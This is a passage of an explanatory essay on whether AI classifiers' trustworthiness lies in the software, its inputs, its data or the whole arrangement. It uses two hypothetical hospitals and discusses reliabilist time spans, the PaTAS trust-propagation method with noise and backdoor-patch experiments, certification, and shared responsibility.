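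Whether a belief is justified can depend on how widespread the misleading conditions are. Philosophers have long discussed a driver who knows barns well but has entered an area full of painted fronts that only look like barns. On Buijsman's account, her belief that she is looking at a barn may be justified if the area is small and unjustified if it covers the whole range of similar cases. By the same reasoning, a fault in one scanner might leave a classifier's answers justified, while the same fault in every scanner of a popular model would not.

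For corrupted inputs, the measure of similarity matters as much as the size of the range. If the hospital compares pixels, it will group misfiled scans with correctly filed ones, because the images themselves are sound. The figure for similar scans would then be the same at a hospital that misfiles one scan in a thousand and at one that misfiles one in ten. To distinguish these rates, the hospital has to compare where the scans came from and how it handled them. Each refinement leaves fewer graded cases in the range, so the estimate becomes less certain.

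### The span of time

A range of inputs also needs a span of time, and Frise complains that reliabilists have rarely specified one. He sets out five ways to do it. To see how much they differ, suppose that South grades 1,000 scans a year. The classifier gets 960 right in the first year, 780 in the second, when the detector is failing, and 960 in the third, after the repair. South calls it reliable if at least 90% of its answers are correct. (Frise assumes a minimum just above half.) If errors are spread evenly within each year, the five accounts give these results:

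| Account | What must be good enough | Result at South |
|---|---|---|
| Enduring | The running total at every moment | Never reliable, because the total falls to 87% |
| Opportune | The running total at one chosen moment, here the end of year three | Always reliable, at exactly 90% |
| Period | The answers between two fixed dates, here year two | Never reliable, at 78% |
| Historical | The running total so far | Reliable until the middle of year two, then not until the end of year three |
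| Proximate | The answers near the present | Reliable in years one and three, unreliable in year two |

The historical account would be a poor guide for the hospital, even though it is the most natural reading of "track record". On this account, the classifier is reliable for the first six months of the fault and unreliable for almost a year after the repair. The proximate account follows the detector's condition much better, but "near the present" includes answers the classifier has not yet given, so nobody has all the evidence at the time.

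Frise argues that reliabilism fails as a theory of justified belief whatever time span is used to measure reliability. He objects, among other things, that some spans would let people learn about the world without looking at it. Suppose someone is sure that perception justifies beliefs, and that it can do so only if most perceptual beliefs, past and future, are true. She could then deduce that most people will not spend the future connected to machines that simulate a false reality. A doctor who was sure that the classifier's answers were justified could likewise deduce that the detector had not failed, which is close to Roxanne's reasoning about her fuel gauge.

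Frise also objects that a single case can make too much difference. At the end of year three, South has 2,700 correct answers out of 3,000. One more error would have put the classifier below 90%, and on the opportune account this would change the status of every answer it gave. On accounts that let reliability change over time, a few answers could make a process near the minimum switch repeatedly between reliable and unreliable.

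These objections are more serious for a theory of justification than for a hospital such as South. South needs a figure to decide whether to keep using the classifier, and any cut-off will make some single case decisive. It can also inspect the detector instead of deducing its condition. Durán might appeal to propensities to avoid the problem, but Frise replies that if performance does not settle whether a process is reliable, it is unclear how anyone could test its reliability.

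### Trust passed on from the data

If the detector causes the errors, one could also start with trust in the detector's images and calculate how much of it reaches the answer. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, do this for neural networks with subjective logic, a form of probability that represents ignorance separately from doubt. An opinion in subjective logic has three parts, trust, distrust and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* pieces of evidence in favour and *s* against, the opinion is

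trust = r/(r + s + 2), distrust = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

If North's detector passes 18 checks out of 18, the opinion on its images is (0.9, 0, 0.1). If South's passes 2 out of 8, the opinion is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Someone who has no evidence starts from (0, 0, 1).

PaTAS runs a second network alongside the classifier, with one node for each neuron, and passes opinions through it. Each input first meets a weight, one of the numbers that the classifier learned in training. PaTAS discounts the opinion on the input by the trust in that weight. In the simplest form of discounting, it multiplies trust and distrust by the trust in the weight, and the remainder becomes uncertainty. If trust in the weight is 0.8, then

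North: (0.9, 0, 0.1) → (0.72, 0, 0.28)

South: (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) → (0.16, 0.48, 0.36)

Each node then uses a form of averaging to combine the opinions that reach it, and passes the result to the next layer. PaTAS derives trust in a neuron's weights during training by counting small corrections to them as evidence in their favour and large corrections as evidence against them. It adjusts the result for trust in the training inputs and labels.

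#### Experiments with corrupted features and labels

In one experiment, Ouattara and colleagues trained a small network to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements of each sample. They damaged the measurements or the labels, then assigned opinions to match the damage. They rated data with random noise "uncertain" and data that had been replaced "distrusted".

| Features | Labels | Trust in the output | Test accuracy |
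|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Trusted | 0.88 | 97% |
| Uncertain | Trusted | 0.32 | 96% |
| Trusted | Uncertain | 0.29 | 94% |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 0.28 | 85% |
| Same damage, rated partly distrusted | Same damage, rated partly distrusted | 0.11 | 85% |

Noise in the features reduced trust by almost two thirds but accuracy by only one percentage point. In the last two rows, the damage and the accuracy were the same, but trust fell from 0.28 to 0.11 because the researchers had assigned a worse opinion to the data. So part of the score reflects the assessor's view of the data rather than the network's performance.

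Another experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. In a third of the training pictures, the researchers added a small patch and swapped the labels of sixes and nines. The network learned to misread sixes that carried the patch:

| Test pictures | Accuracy | Trust in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Threes without a patch | 98.0% | 0.884 |
| Sixes without a patch | 97.6% | 0.503 |
| Sixes with a patch | 1.0% | 0.503 |

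The trust score was 0.503 both when accuracy was 97.6% and when it was 1.0%. Even when the researchers marked the patch itself as distrusted, the score fell only to 0.493. So the score does not measure accuracy. Ouattara and colleagues define it as the degree to which reliable evidence supports an output, and state that it is not a probability of correctness.

The low score for ordinary sixes is still useful because it shows that the network learned to read sixes from bad data, which cannot be seen from an accuracy of 97.6%. But the researchers knew which labels they had corrupted and gave PaTAS that information. They later replaced their hand-made opinions about the test pictures with estimates of how typical each pixel was. Estimates from clean data separated patched pictures from clean ones perfectly, but when the estimates came from the poisoned training set, the AUC fell to 0.73 for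 one digit and 0.67 for the other.

PaTAS can also check a network for corrupted labels without any test data. In another experiment, trust fell from 0.998 to 0.682 when 10% of the training labels were wrong, and to 0.681 when half were wrong. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 94.7% with 10% wrong and to 82.8% with half wrong. The trust score therefore detected the wrong labels but did not distinguish a few from many. With more informative opinions about the labels, it fell in steps as the share of wrong labels rose. A simpler method, which counts the training labels that contradict the network's confident answers, estimated the two shares closely, at 9.9% and 46.1%, but it requires access to the training data.

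PaTAS also doesn't account for how strongly an input influences the answer. A fault affecting only the black border of an X-ray would lower the trust in the output even if the classifier ignored the border.

Gopinath and colleagues treat the trustworthiness of data as only one component of a system's trustworthiness. An unsafe model remains unsafe even with good data, and bad data may do no harm if the system detects them and switches to a safe state. They define data trustworthiness as the extent to which verifiable evidence justifies relying on data for a specified task, at a given time and in a given context. In one study they reviewed, researchers combined measures of data quality into a score and found that, as they added noise, the score fell as prediction error rose (a correlation of −0.95). Trust in data can therefore follow accuracy closely when only noise varies.

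### The whole arrangement

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published the much-cited *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. According to Rathkopf and Heinrichs, the guidelines do not define trustworthiness, and apply the term both to the technology and to "the socio-technical systems involving AI applications". Rathkopf and Heinrichs compare this to assuming that trust in a prison system is the same as trust in a prisoner. They doubt that the technology is the kind of thing people can trust, and think people should hope to trust the institutions that manage it.

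Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, reach a related conclusion from within computational reliabilism. Their example is a robot being developed at their institution, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, to explore dangerous buildings for the emergency services. Suppose the robot's screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door, while one who knows the system's limits will draw a more careful conclusion from the same output. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the process that produces a person's belief must be reliable, and that this process includes the person. They note that Durán has recently described the process as broader than the algorithm, but object that he has not worked out the consequences.

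This can reverse the ranking of the two hospitals. Suppose a doctor at South knows exactly which scans the failing detector has spoiled and ignores the classifier's answers for them. She relies on the classifier for the other 600 of every 1,000 scans, and it is right on 588 of those, or 98%. A doctor at North who accepts every answer is right 96% of the time. The doctor at South has to read 400 scans herself, and real faults are rarely so easy to identify. But the example shows that a user's knowledge can matter more than the classifier's accuracy.

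Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required share of true beliefs rises with the stakes. In a well-known example they draw on, someone remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays and decides to deposit a cheque then. If a mistake would cost her a small fine, most people would say that she knows the bank will be open. If a mistake would be disastrous, many would say that she doesn't know until she has checked. Philosophers call this effect pragmatic encroachment. Some reject it and would say that the stakes change what she should do, not what she knows. A hospital doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides would tell it to demand more evidence before relying on the classifier to send patients home than before using it to sort a queue.

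Most users cannot assess such a process themselves. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want independent certifiers, who would receive a "construction model" of each system that lists its main parts, the problems its developers foresee and the measures they have taken. Computational reliabilism was meant to justify relying on systems that nobody can fully explain, but on this view it still requires some transparency. Certifiers would also have to check that users are properly trained. For example, the robot's radiation map shows radiation from solid objects, so an officer in a contaminated laboratory could misread it unless someone had explained its limits. Schmidt and Blatt illustrate their proposal with this one project and do not test whether certification makes users' beliefs more accurate.

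### One model with two scores

A model's accuracy can depend a lot on its scaffold, the software around it. Suppose a testing organisation gives a language model a set of puzzle games whose rules it has to work out. The model solves 60% of the games with a plain scaffold that treats every company's models alike, and 95% with one that the model's maker designed to help it keep track of earlier moves.

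Each of these scores belongs to the model and scaffold together, because neither could have produced it alone. Both scores can therefore be correct. The 60% is better for comparing models from different companies, because the plain scaffold favours none of them, but a customer who plans to run the model with its maker's scaffold has more reason to look at the 95%.

The two scores fit less well with the idea that trustworthiness comes from the data. The gap between them could arise even if both scaffolds gave the model only true information about the games, because a model can use sound data badly when it comes in an unsuitable form. An assessment of data quality alone would not detect this.

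### Who must act when accuracy falls

Each answer to the original question also implies something about who has to respond when South's accuracy drops to 78%:

| Where trustworthiness lies | Equally trustworthy at North and South? | Who has to look for the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Yes | The manufacturer |
| The match with the inputs | No | The manufacturer states the range, and the hospital checks that it is still within it |
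| The data | No | The technicians for the scans, and the manufacturer for the training data |
| The whole arrangement | Depends on what the doctors know and do | Everyone with an assigned duty, including certifiers |

If South treats trustworthiness as a property of the software, it will complain to the manufacturer. The manufacturer will rerun last year's scans, get the same answers and correctly report that the classifier has not changed, while the detector keeps failing. If South looks only at its data, it will find this fault quickly but could miss a faulty software update that lowers accuracy on sound scans.

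A manufacturer and a hospital can share responsibility for matching software to its inputs only if the range of suitable inputs is described precisely. If the instructions say only "chest X-rays", South is within the range even with a failing detector. If the manufacturer specifies the types of machine, the exposure and the share of bedside scans in its tests, the hospital can check whether its own scans are similar.

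The view that trustworthiness belongs to the whole arrangement covers the most causes, but it risks letting each party leave the checking to another. The doctors may assume that the technicians are watching the detector, the technicians that the manufacturer would report a problem, and the manufacturer that the certifier has approved the hospital's procedures. South can reduce this risk by naming one person who must investigate every alarm, whatever its cause. That person can then use the methods for separating bad inputs from a worse classifier to find out who has to make the repair.

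Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that neural networks will make some errors that no one could have been expected to foresee, and that patients should be able to receive compensation without identifying someone to blame. A patient whom South wrongly sent home could then receive compensation without waiting for the hospital and the manufacturer to agree on whether the detector or the classifier had failed.
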